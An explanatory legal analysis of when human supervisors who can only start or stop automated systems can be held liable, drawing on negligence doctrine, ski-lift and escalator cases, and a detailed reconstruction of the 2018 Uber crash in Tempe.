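# Legal responsibility of human supervisors who can only switch highly automated systems on or off

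## What on-off control is and when the law can blame the person who has it

On-off control is the power to start, continue or halt a system without otherwise changing what it does. People with this kind of control include an attendant watching an escalator, an attendant on a driverless shuttle who can press an emergency button but cannot steer, and a soldier who can launch a weapon or call it off but cannot guide it in flight. Here, "supervisor" means the individual whose task is to watch the system or be on call for it, whatever a particular law calls them.

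When such a system hurts someone, the supervisor is rarely the only one a court could hold responsible. An operating company runs the system and usually employs the supervisor. A manufacturer designed the system, including its software, or placed it on the market. Often a public authority or an independent body has also approved the system, the area where it may work, or the company that runs it. Any of these approvals is called certification.

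Victims can seek compensation mainly through negligence or strict liability. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take, where the failure causes harm. Strict liability is a duty to compensate without proof of fault, and legislatures usually place it on companies and owners, not on employees. Claims against a supervisor, like most prosecutions, therefore depend on whether anyone could have expected a person who could only switch the system on or off to do better.

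### Two choices and no more

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts human roles in automated systems by how much a person's answers can change the result. It borrows the idea of an "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can and cannot work out by following rules. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can, at certain points, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The paper treats the human as the oracle.

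Chiodo and colleagues classify the human's role by counting "real queries". A question is a real query only if the program's path forks there and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. If there are no real queries, the human is doing trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one, and the answer to it is the output, the role is endpoint action. If there are more, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, the role is involved interaction.

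Chiodo and colleagues treat the emergency stop as a special case. A human may answer any query with a stop, which halts the machine at once with no output, and this blank does not count as one of the possible outputs. A person with on-off control can only choose "proceed" or "halt", and so answers no real queries. The machine computes the same function whoever is watching, and the watcher decides only whether it produces a result.

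Their example is a route planner in a car. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the machine shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Under endpoint action, the machine shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver starts with a wish to visit a sibling, then answers a series of questions about when to go, what to bring and whether anyone else is coming. Each question can depend on the earlier answers, and the machine may end by suggesting the train or another day.

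Counting buttons or screens does not show which role a person has. Someone who answers twenty questions that the software ignores is still a trivial monitor. On this analysis, a bank that accepts every applicant above a certain credit score has reverted from endpoint action to trivial monitoring.

The model needs a correction for physical machines because a halted vehicle, unlike a halted calculation, can still endanger people, for example if it stops across a railway line. The safe state is the condition a system should reach when stopped, such as a vehicle standing where it endangers no one. If the system cannot reach a safe state, halting it is a choice that may itself harm people. Chiodo and colleagues also apply their label a little loosely to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, since its driver could brake and steer as well as let it run.

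Trivial monitoring is likely to go wrong in several ways, according to a taxonomy based on ethics consultations with start-up companies and a reading of the literature. A passive watcher may tire, come to over-trust the machine (automation bias), lack the courage to stop it, or believe they lack the authority. Having a human visibly present can also hide faults in the design of the job, because everyone assumes that person could intervene. The taxonomy does not measure how often supervisors fail, but its predictions matter legally because a company that can predict a lapse has a harder time treating it as the supervisor's personal failing.

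### What a court must find

The wording differs between legal systems, but a claimant who sues a supervisor in negligence must generally establish that the supervisor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Duty is seldom hard to establish, since the supervisor's job is to watch for danger. Breach depends on what a reasonable person at the same post, with the same information, would have done. If the complaint is that the supervisor failed to press stop, causation depends on whether pressing it would have prevented the injury or made it less severe.

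On-off control can make causation look simpler than it is. Chiodo and colleagues point out that in involved interaction, nobody may be able to tell which of the many exchanges between human and machine led to the harm. In trivial monitoring, the human's part is clear because there are only two decisions, whether to use the system and whether to stop it. But a clear record of what the supervisor did or failed to do does not by itself explain the accident, and it can draw attention away from other causes, such as an incorrect sensor reading of the road or a roster that put an exhausted person on the night shift.

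For cases where the causes of harm are hard to separate, Chiodo and colleagues look to the British asbestos litigation. Workers with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, had often been exposed by several employers in turn, and doctors could not establish whose fibres caused the disease. The House of Lords held that every employer who had materially increased the risk could be liable, and courts sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. The Compensation Act 2006 then let a claimant recover full damages from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others. By the same reasoning, poor training or overwork could count as a material increase in risk. Critics object that the judges decided the asbestos cases on policy rather than legal principle, so extending them to automated systems is a proposal and far from settled law.

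A civil claimant may want to prove the supervisor's fault mainly to recover damages from the employer. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, a doctrine American lawyers call *respondeat superior*. In criminal law, however, a convicted supervisor bears the punishment personally.

*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) sets out the German test for criminal negligence. The accused must have caused the harm, been able to foresee it, and failed to take the care necessary to avert it. The paper's examples of people who escape liability are someone who touches a wire with no reason to suspect that it is connected to a bomb, and a train driver who sees a child on the tracks but cannot stop in time. A supervisor with a stop button can easily lack both knowledge of the danger and time to avert it. In the United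 States, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from the standard of reasonable care, so a brief lapse that justifies damages may still fall short of a crime.

De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots* that, under Article 12(3) of the Swiss Criminal Code, a lack of care is culpable if a person fails to exercise the care that the circumstances demand and their personal capabilities allow.

Countries also differ in whether prosecutors can charge the company. American courts have accepted corporate criminal liability for more than a century. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend recounts that a German draft law on corporate sanctions failed in 2021, which left administrative fines as the main penalty against companies there. Where only human beings can commit crimes, the person who had the on-off control is among the few people a prosecutor can charge.

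### Switching on, and failing to switch off

A supervisor with on-off control can go wrong through an act, by starting a system or returning it to service after a fault, or through an omission, by letting it run when it should stop. The law treats acts and omissions differently.

Whether a person can be blamed for switching a system on depends on what they could foresee at the time. Gless and colleagues compare someone who releases an unpredictable robot to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, since that is why the cage is kept shut. They aim the comparison at producers, programmers and owners, but it also fits a supervisor who starts a shuttle knowing that its brakes are faulty. It fits badly where the supervisor starts a certified machine on the employer's instructions and with no sign of trouble, because that supervisor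 has no reason to expect danger.

An omission is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act. A passer-by who watches an escalator drag someone's coat into the machinery may have no such duty, depending on the country, but the attendant accepted one by taking the job. De Snaijer reports that Swiss lawyers treat surgeons as "guarantors of supervision" over the robots they use. Someone who creates a danger, even lawfully, can also have a duty to act. According to Gless and colleagues, a German producer who sells a product in full compliance with the rules must still respond to later reports of injuries with warnings, a recall or a halt to sales. The producer therefore also has to decide whether to stop, though it has weeks to do so. If it does nothing, it may be guilty of injury or homicide by omission.

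A person who had a duty to act can be blamed for not acting only if acting could have made a difference. De Snaijer writes that a surgeon does not breach the duty of care if a cautious and careful surgeon could not have regained control of the robot in time. The same reasoning protects a supervisor who could no longer have changed the outcome by switching the system on or off.

A supervisor who should never have taken the post can still be at fault. Swiss lawyers call this *Übernahmeverschulden*, fault in taking on a task that one cannot properly perform. A surgeon who cannot take over when the robot fails is negligent for having started the operation, even if they could do nothing at the critical moment. So is a surgeon who ignores an alert because they don't understand it. The doctrine shifts the inquiry from the last few seconds to the day when the person accepted the job. It needs some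 care when applied to an employee on a driverless shuttle. A surgeon is a trained professional who can judge the limits of their own skill and decline to operate, but a newly hired attendant knows about the machine only what the operating company has taught them and may have no way of discovering that the training was inadequate. In that case, the company that assigned them may be mostly at fault.

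Fault is harder to judge when someone ignores a warning. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, consider machines that monitor their users for tiredness or drink. If courts presume negligence whenever a user ignores such a machine's warning, monitored users may be held to a stricter standard than unmonitored people doing the same thing. A supervisor who gets forty false alarms a shift could raise a similar objection. Whether that objection succeeds should depend on how often the alarms are false and what the company said about them.

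A supervisor's failure to press stop does not necessarily free everyone else from responsibility. Under German doctrine, and according to American scholars, a later, independent act can break the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. In an example from Gless and colleagues, a driver injures someone in a traffic accident, and the victim then dies because someone sets fire to the hospital. The driver is not responsible for the death. A supervisor's inattention is very different from arson, because the manufacturer installed the stop button in case someone needed to press it and could foresee that someone might press it late.

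### Trusting a certified machine

People who work together cannot check everything their colleagues do. Swiss law deals with this through the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), which began in road traffic law. A driver may assume that other drivers will obey the rules, and a surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is competent, so each is generally responsible only for their own conduct. The assumption lapses when concrete signs suggest it is wrong.

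De Snaijer concludes that the principle does not extend to robots. This is not explicit in any statute or judgment, but courts have applied the principle only to human beings, and a robot cannot bear criminal responsibility. If the surgeon could rely on the robot and the robot could not be guilty, there might be no one to hold responsible for the injury. The surgeon therefore remains responsible for what the robot does, except in cases such as a complete failure or movements that contradict the surgeon's instructions.

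De Snaijer thinks this result unreasonable and proposes "certification-based trust". The surgeon should distrust a robot until a competent authority has certified it as safe, and should then be able to rely on it while still responding to signs of a defect. Constant checking would defeat the purpose of a machine that is more precise than a human hand. Surgeons also risk liability if the robot injures a patient, and may risk it if they refuse a robot that would have done better. Society already accepts some deaths in surgery as a permissible risk. De Snaijer acknowledges that Swiss law does not currently accept the European CE mark as a sufficient basis for such trust.

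A supervisor with on-off control has in one respect a stronger claim to trust the machine than the surgeon, who plans the robot's work and must be able to finish the operation by hand, because the supervisor did not program the machine and cannot do its job. But the claim is also weaker in another respect, because the supervisor is there in case the machine fails and so cannot simply assume that it will not. The limit built into the principle offers a way to reconcile these points. A supervisor could assume that a certified machine is working properly within the area and conditions its certificate covers, without second-guessing each movement, but would have to act once something visible suggested otherwise. The dispute would then be about what was visible and whether the supervisor had the training to recognise it.

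Certification can also work against the supervisor it is meant to protect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who says of aircraft accidents that if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification process, the pilot is the only part of the system left to have malfunctioned. A supervisor can cite a certificate to argue that they were entitled to rely on the machine, but the manufacturer can cite the same certificate to argue that the machine was in order and attention should turn to the supervisor. De Snaijer's proposal helps supervisors only if courts accept the supervisor's argument and examine the limits of what the certifier tested.

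### When a reasonable supervisor presses stop

American courts often judge reasonable care by a test named after Judge Learned Hand. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a party is negligent under this test if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the gravity of the loss (L).

For someone with on-off control the precaution is to press stop. Let p be the chance of harm if the system runs on, H the size of that harm and S the cost of stopping. One more quantity is necessary, because a stop may come too late to prevent everything. Let e be the share of the harm that stopping now would avert. Running on then has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping has an expected cost of p × H × (1 − e) + S, because some of the harm still gets through and the stop has a price of its own. Stopping is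 the cheaper course when

p × H × e > S

S is the burden in Hand's formula, and the left-hand side is the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. Nobody at a control desk does this calculation, but it shows which facts a reasonable decision depends on.

Suppose a warning light comes on, and one in fifty such warnings precedes an accident, so p = 0.02. The accident would cost 2,000,000 units of currency, and stopping would cost 5,000 in delay and disruption. If the machine can still shed most of its speed, stopping might avert 80% of the harm, so e = 0.8. The gain from stopping is then 0.02 × 2,000,000 × 0.8 = 32,000, far more than 5,000, so the supervisor should stop. If the same warning, with the same danger, came so late that stopping would avert only a tenth of the harm, the gain would fall to 4,000. That is less than the cost of stopping, so the supervisor should let the system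 run. The break-even point is e = 0.125.

S needs as much attention as the danger ahead. If stopping would leave a shuttle standing in fast traffic, S includes the risk of a collision from behind. If that risk raises S to 40,000, the first answer reverses, because 32,000 is now less than S.

The supervisor can often look for another second before deciding. Suppose a second look would show for certain whether the warning is genuine, but the delay would lower e from 0.8 to 0.6. Stopping at once has an expected cost of 13,000, made up of 8,000 in harm that still gets through and 5,000 for the stop. Looking first has an expected cost of 16,100, so the supervisor should stop at once. If the delay lowered e only to 0.75, looking first would be better, with an expected cost of 10,100. A hesitation that seems careless in a video of the accident may therefore have been sensible, depending on how fast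 the chance to prevent harm was shrinking.

The supervisor can see very little of this from the seat. The best evidence of p is in the manufacturer's test results and the operating company's incident records. The supervisor may see part of H, such as a pedestrian ahead, but perhaps not the passengers standing in the rear compartment. The value of e depends on braking distance and on the delay between the press and the response, while S depends on where the machine comes to rest and what is behind it. The supervisor will have no time for arithmetic, so the company has to work out beforehand how often each kind of warning is genuine, what harm is at stake, how much of it a stop can still prevent, and whom the stop itself would endanger. It must then turn the answers into instructions, for instance to stop at any obstacle warning except on a level crossing. If the instruction is only "Press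 the button if it seems unsafe", the supervisor has to guess all four quantities.

Htin doubts that courts can apply Hand's test reliably to opaque systems. The burden of checking a machine that perceives what humans cannot is almost impossible to define, and data on failures are scarce. Judges are then prone to infer from the accident itself that someone must have been careless. In the example above, forty-nine of every fifty warnings were harmless, but the court will see only the one that was not. Htin would put more of the burden on companies. Developers would have to show that people can actually oversee their systems, and deployers would have to train staff for failures as well as for normal running. Both would have to monitor the systems in service, and deployers would have to report serious failures and near misses so that estimates of probability improve. A deeper objection to the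 test is that it weighs a person's life against a train's delay. Htin notes that some scholars prefer non-economic accounts of negligence for such reasons. Even on those accounts, a supervisor would need to know the same four things.

### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Two opposite failures can follow an accident with an automated system. One is a responsibility gap, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) defines as harm that no one can attribute to a single identifiable agent, because design, data, training, deployment and use all played a part. Weigend attributes the gap to the number of contributors and to machines that learn and so behave in ways even a careful maker could not predict. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap or a public accountability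 gap, nobody can explain why the accident happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it.

The other failure is the moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a human who absorbs blame for a system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A supervisor with a stop button can easily become one. If the supervisor has neither the time nor the information to use the button, putting them in charge of it closes the responsibility gap only on paper. It closes the culpability gap, because someone can now be blamed for the harm, but still nobody is in a position to prevent it.

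Supervisors can still be at fault. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making scapegoats of them, but make an exception for people who were deliberately malicious or seriously negligent. To distinguish those people from scapegoats, a court or legislator needs answers to four questions.

1. *What could the supervisor do?* The button may have halted the machine at once, after a delay, or only by leaving it somewhere dangerous. Some supervisors can also brake, steer or call for help, and more power justifies more blame.
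2. *What did they know?* This covers training, instructions and the signals on the day. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. Without such a log a court has to guess.
3. *How much time did they have?* The clock starts when a reasonable supervisor could first have recognised the danger. Some systems issue a takeover request, a signal that a human must act within a set time, which British law calls a transition demand. Others give no warning until a stop is useless.
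4. *Who else carried legal duties?* The manufacturer may have had to design an adequate warning, the operating company to train and roster its staff, and the certifier to test the conditions in which the accident happened. They had months to do their part.

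## Escalators, ski lifts and railways: older duties to press stop

Courts and regulators dealt with people who could stop a machine but not steer it long before driverless vehicles existed. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez compares escalators, process plants and railways, which differ in who may stop them, on what signal, and the consequences of a wrongful stop. Ski lifts resemble escalators but have a paid attendant at the controls, so some of the clearest decisions on stopping too late involve them.

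### Who may stop the machine, and on what signal

Anyone may stop an escalator as soon as they see someone in danger. On a typical machine described by Technical Safety BC, British Columbia's safety regulator, the button cuts power to the motor and applies the brakes, which hold the steps in place. The sudden stop can make riders fall. London's railway byelaws therefore make it an offence to stop an escalator except in an emergency. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

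Open access to the stop button also makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a wrongful stop. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), in which Maryland's highest court declined to infer from an escalator accident that the store had been negligent. A sudden stop is weak evidence of the store's negligence if any customer can press the button.

In a process plant, such as a refinery, stopping equipment in the wrong order can cause an accident. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore follow a written shutdown sequence, backed by automatic systems that act when a measurement crosses a set threshold. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers who notice a danger have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably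 believe would kill or seriously injure them. California went further for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Any refinery employee there may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

A stopped train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, if a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal. Engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried these charges, so many employees could stop a train.

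Passengers have less power to stop a train. Since 1868, British law has required trains to give them a way to contact staff. On current trains the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This arrangement works only if passengers know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. Passengers also misuse the alarm. One British train company counted 219 deliberate false alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

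### The death at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. About twelve people walked past him, and roughly 18 minutes passed before anyone called the emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. For more than twenty minutes, nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

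The danger was in plain sight and the riders had the power and plenty of time to stop the machine, but they probably broke no law. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. The main exceptions cover people who created the danger, people with a special relationship to the victim (such as a railway and its passengers), and people who begin a rescue and leave the victim worse off. The two who pulled at McCluskey come closest to the last exception, but nothing reported suggests that they made his position worse. Some countries, including France and Germany, punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could easily do so.

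A notice saying that anyone may press the stop button gives bystanders permission to act, but not a duty to. A paid attendant accepted that duty with the job and should have been trained, so they have less excuse for overlooking the button or doubting their authority to press it.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs the station, also owes its passengers a duty, and McCluskey's family has asked why its staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. In May the district attorney was still investigating. The authority has since run a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Ignorance of the button may have been part of the problem in February, though one quick response cannot show that the campaign worked.

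### Ski-lift attendants in court

In April 2008 a snowboarder named Alan Kegler was getting off a chairlift at Whiteface Mountain, New York, when the jacket tied around his waist caught on the chair. The chair dragged him around the wheel at the top of the lift. He missed the safety gate, which would have stopped the lift automatically, and came to rest above a net at the edge of a thirty-foot drop. The attendant, who had buttons to slow and stop the lift and an emergency brake, was outside the control hut talking to a ski patroller, and ran in to press stop.

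In *Kegler v State of New York* (2012), Kegler's expert estimated that Kegler had travelled about forty feet before the attendant pressed the stop button. The lift moved at up to 7.5 feet per second, so the expert put the delay at about five seconds. Judge Collins rejected the estimate because it made no proper allowance for the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and react. The state's code required attendants to stop the lift "immediately" if keeping it running might endanger a passenger, but did not say how close to the controls they had to stand. The attendant had about ten years' experience and remembered a training video, though the State could find no records of his training. The judge found that he had been close enough and had done what the code required. The claim against the State, which operated the lift, failed.

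Another New York case depended on how early the danger was visible. Christina Tone was riding a chairlift with her eight-year-old son when, some distance before the unloading area, she noticed that their skis had become entangled. Nobody slowed the lift, and she was hurt when she jumped or fell from the chair. In *Tone v Song Mountain Ski Center* (2014), the New York Appellate Division sent the claim of negligent operation to trial. According to the resort's own evidence, attendants at the top could see three or four approaching chairs, as far back as the place where the trouble began, and the lift could stop within 10 to 12 feet. Its training materials told attendants to anticipate problems and to slow or stop the lift if a passenger appeared to be having one. The judges accepted that the resort had trained its staff properly, but that training also made it harder to excuse a failure to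 react. Tone had not signalled for help, so a jury still had to decide whether the attendant should have noticed.

In March 2022, sixteen-year-old Annie Miller failed to sit down properly as she boarded a chairlift at Crested Butte, Colorado. Her father held on to her from the chair while he and people in the queue shouted for someone to stop the lift. She fell about thirty feet and was paralysed. Her father alleged that no attendant was at the loading point to stop the lift. The Colorado Sun reports that two first-year workers were running it and that the chair travelled 243 feet. Even at twice the speed of the Whiteface lift, the chair would have taken about sixteen seconds to travel that far.

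Colorado lift operators have owed passengers the highest degree of care practicable since 1968, according to *Colorado Ski Law in the 21st Century Part 1*. In *Miller v. Crested Butte, LLC* (2024), Miller's father had signed a waiver when he bought the passes. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the waiver barred the claim based on that general duty, but not a claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety rule itself counts as a lack of care. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused the injury.

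The rule required attendants to respond to unusual events by choosing "an appropriate action", which could be helping the passenger, slowing the lift, stopping it, or letting it run while watching. The resort argued that so much discretion left attendants with no definite duty. The majority replied that this reading would make the rule almost meaningless. Justice Márquez, dissenting in part, thought the rule demanded only reasonable care, since an attendant who lets the lift run does not necessarily break it. The dissent has a point about ambiguous situations, but once a girl is hanging from a chair and onlookers are shouting, letting the lift run is hard to defend on either reading.

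In 2025 a jury found that the resort had broken the safety standards but rejected the more serious claim of gross negligence. The jury put losses at $21.1 million and assigned 75% of the fault to the resort and 25% to Miller. A statutory cap on some kinds of damages reduced the award to $12.4 million. Vail Resorts, which owns Crested Butte, agreed to pay it and not to appeal again, according to the radio station AM 590 The Answer.

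### Why the employer usually pays

None of these claimants sued an attendant by name. A company can be liable for a late stop because it was careless itself, for example by training its staff badly or placing the button out of reach. If the attendant was careless, the company is liable as the employer, even if it did nothing wrong. This rule is called vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*.

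The rule does not generally cover independent contractors, and a case can depend on what counts as part of an employee's work. An attendant who misses a trapped passenger because he is chatting to a colleague is doing his job badly, and the employer is liable. If he had left the mountain on a private errand, the employer could argue he was no longer acting in the course of his work. In Tone's case the court dismissed the claims that the resort had trained and supervised its staff badly, but she could still win if the attendant had been careless.

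Courts justify vicarious liability partly by reasoning that the employer profits from the work, controls how staff do it, and can insure against accidents. The attendant remains liable too, and some legal systems let the employer recover the damages from the attendant, but claimants usually sue the company because it can pay. Vicarious liability still depends on the employee's fault, so if the attendant had no fair chance to prevent the harm, the claimant must show that the company itself was at fault.

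Four people died at Dreamworld, a theme park in Queensland, Australia, in October 2016, in an accident that shows how much a company can contribute to staff stopping a machine too late. A water pump failed on a river-rapids ride, and a raft stuck on the rails near a moving conveyor. Another raft hit it and partly flipped. Staff were slow to stop the ride, and the conveyor shook the jammed raft until a fourth person fell into the machinery, according to OHS Career's *Dreamworld inquiry wraps*.

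One young operator had an emergency stop within reach but did not know it. She had trained on the ride only that morning, and someone had told her "not to worry about that button, no-one uses it". Clayton Utz's *The Dreamworld tragedy*, a law firm's account of the coroner's findings, adds that operators had to make more than 36 checks in under a minute and never practised for emergencies. The pump had already failed twice that day. InDaily Queensland's *Dreamworld 'frighteningly unsophisticated'* (2020) reports that, despite recommendations, the park had never installed one control that would shut down the whole ride. The coroner suspected the operating company, Ardent Leisure, of an offence and referred the findings to the authorities, as the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2020) confirmed. Ardent later pleaded guilty to safety offences.

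### When a duty to stop can be enforced

A duty to stop is easiest to enforce when the danger is obvious to the person at the controls, as when a passenger is hanging from a ski-lift chair. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff heard several alarms but blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, when the real cause was a toxic chemical that killed four workers. Failing to stop after an alarm with a common, harmless explanation is much weaker evidence of carelessness than failing to stop in a visible emergency.

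The person must also have enough time to press stop after the danger becomes recognisable. Kegler's claim failed because the attendant had only about five seconds and needed some of that time to react. Miller's fall took longer, and people were shouting throughout. Neither court set a minimum time, and the time available depends on where the attendant is standing and how quickly the machine can halt.

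Stopping must also make people safer. Stopping a chairlift usually does, because passengers can wait in their seats. But a stop button cannot guarantee safety if the brakes have failed. According to Technical Safety BC's *Granville Station Escalator Runaway Incident* (2023), a broken gearbox disabled an escalator's brakes in Vancouver in 2023. The weight of the riders made it run too fast even after someone pressed the emergency stop, and riders fell and piled up at the bottom. Whoever pressed the button did what a careful person should, and any fault lay elsewhere.

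Sometimes stopping a machine causes harm because nobody has explained the consequences. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes with pressure. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing forty-seven people. Canadian and American regulators responded with new rules on how railways must secure a stopped train.

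## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: the safety driver prosecuted, the company not

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and later charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat. In the ski-lift cases, by contrast, the injured people sued the employer, not the attendants.

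Vasquez was the supervisor. Uber was the operating company and, because it developed the software, also a manufacturer. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes to prevent further accidents and does not assign legal blame. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages.

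### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

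| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classification changes to unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle; the software soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
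| 1.5 | Classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classification returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

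Chiodo and colleagues write that the software first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB it still had a plan to avoid Herzberg at that point. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's design kept the software from braking at that point. Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what police later found the car could manage on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software did nothing for one second, which gave it time to check that the hazard was real and gave the supervisor time to take over. It did not alert the supervisor when that second began. If it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, never braking hard just to make the impact less severe.

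Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. That fear was reasonable, since a car that stops without cause can be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although those figures do not show how many followed needless braking. But if the system is designed to hold back from braking, the safety driver has to brake instead.

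### More than on-off control

Vasquez could take over at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the console. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that she could brake and steer but still class her role as trivial monitoring, because she could not change the software's decisions in more complex ways.

Their label works if the machine is the software. Any touch on the brake or wheel disengaged it, so every intervention halted the software. But the car was still moving, and where it went next depended on how Vasquez drove it. If the machine is the car, her role falls outside their definition, because her choices led to different outcomes. The car is the better choice for judging liability because it killed Herzberg.

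The Tempe crash is therefore a borderline case. Like a shuttle attendant with a stop button, Vasquez mostly watched and rarely acted. But she could also swerve and choose how hard to brake, so she is easier to blame for failing to prevent the crash than an attendant would be.

### Whether a driver watching the road could have stopped

A car moving at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, needs this distance to stop:

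v × t + v² ÷ 2a

According to NTSB data, the car travelled at about 20 m/s for most of the approach. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 30 metres before braking begins and another 29 metres while braking. The total is about 59 metres, or 2.9 seconds of travel at the original speed. At 19 m/s, roughly the car's speed in the last second or so, it would need 54 metres to stop, which is also 2.9 seconds of travel. At 20 m/s with the stronger braking that police measured, about 9 m/s², it would need about 52 metres.

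Someone watching the road therefore had to start reacting about three seconds before impact. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The car's video seems to support her, since Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. If a driver could have seen no more than the camera recorded, even an attentive one would have had only half a second to brake and would have hit Herzberg at about 37 mph instead of 39.

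However, the NTSB's investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that people could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her.

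At that moment the car was still on a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the point where the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site. By then Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's. An attentive driver who needed 59 metres to stop would have had 15 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to spare.

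The NTSB calculated that a driver had to be braking at full force within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, which leaves only 0.4 seconds to spare after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. It appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time, about two seconds, from the 3.9 seconds remaining before impact. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Slowing down without stopping might also have been enough, by giving Herzberg more time to walk clear.

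On either calculation the margin was under a second. A supervisor may need longer to react than an ordinary driver, because the supervisor must also decide whether the software is about to brake, and Uber expected its supervisors to intervene only when a collision was imminent. A supervisor who watched Herzberg throughout but waited a second to see whether the car would slow down might still have hit her, and would have had a far more defensible case than Vasquez.

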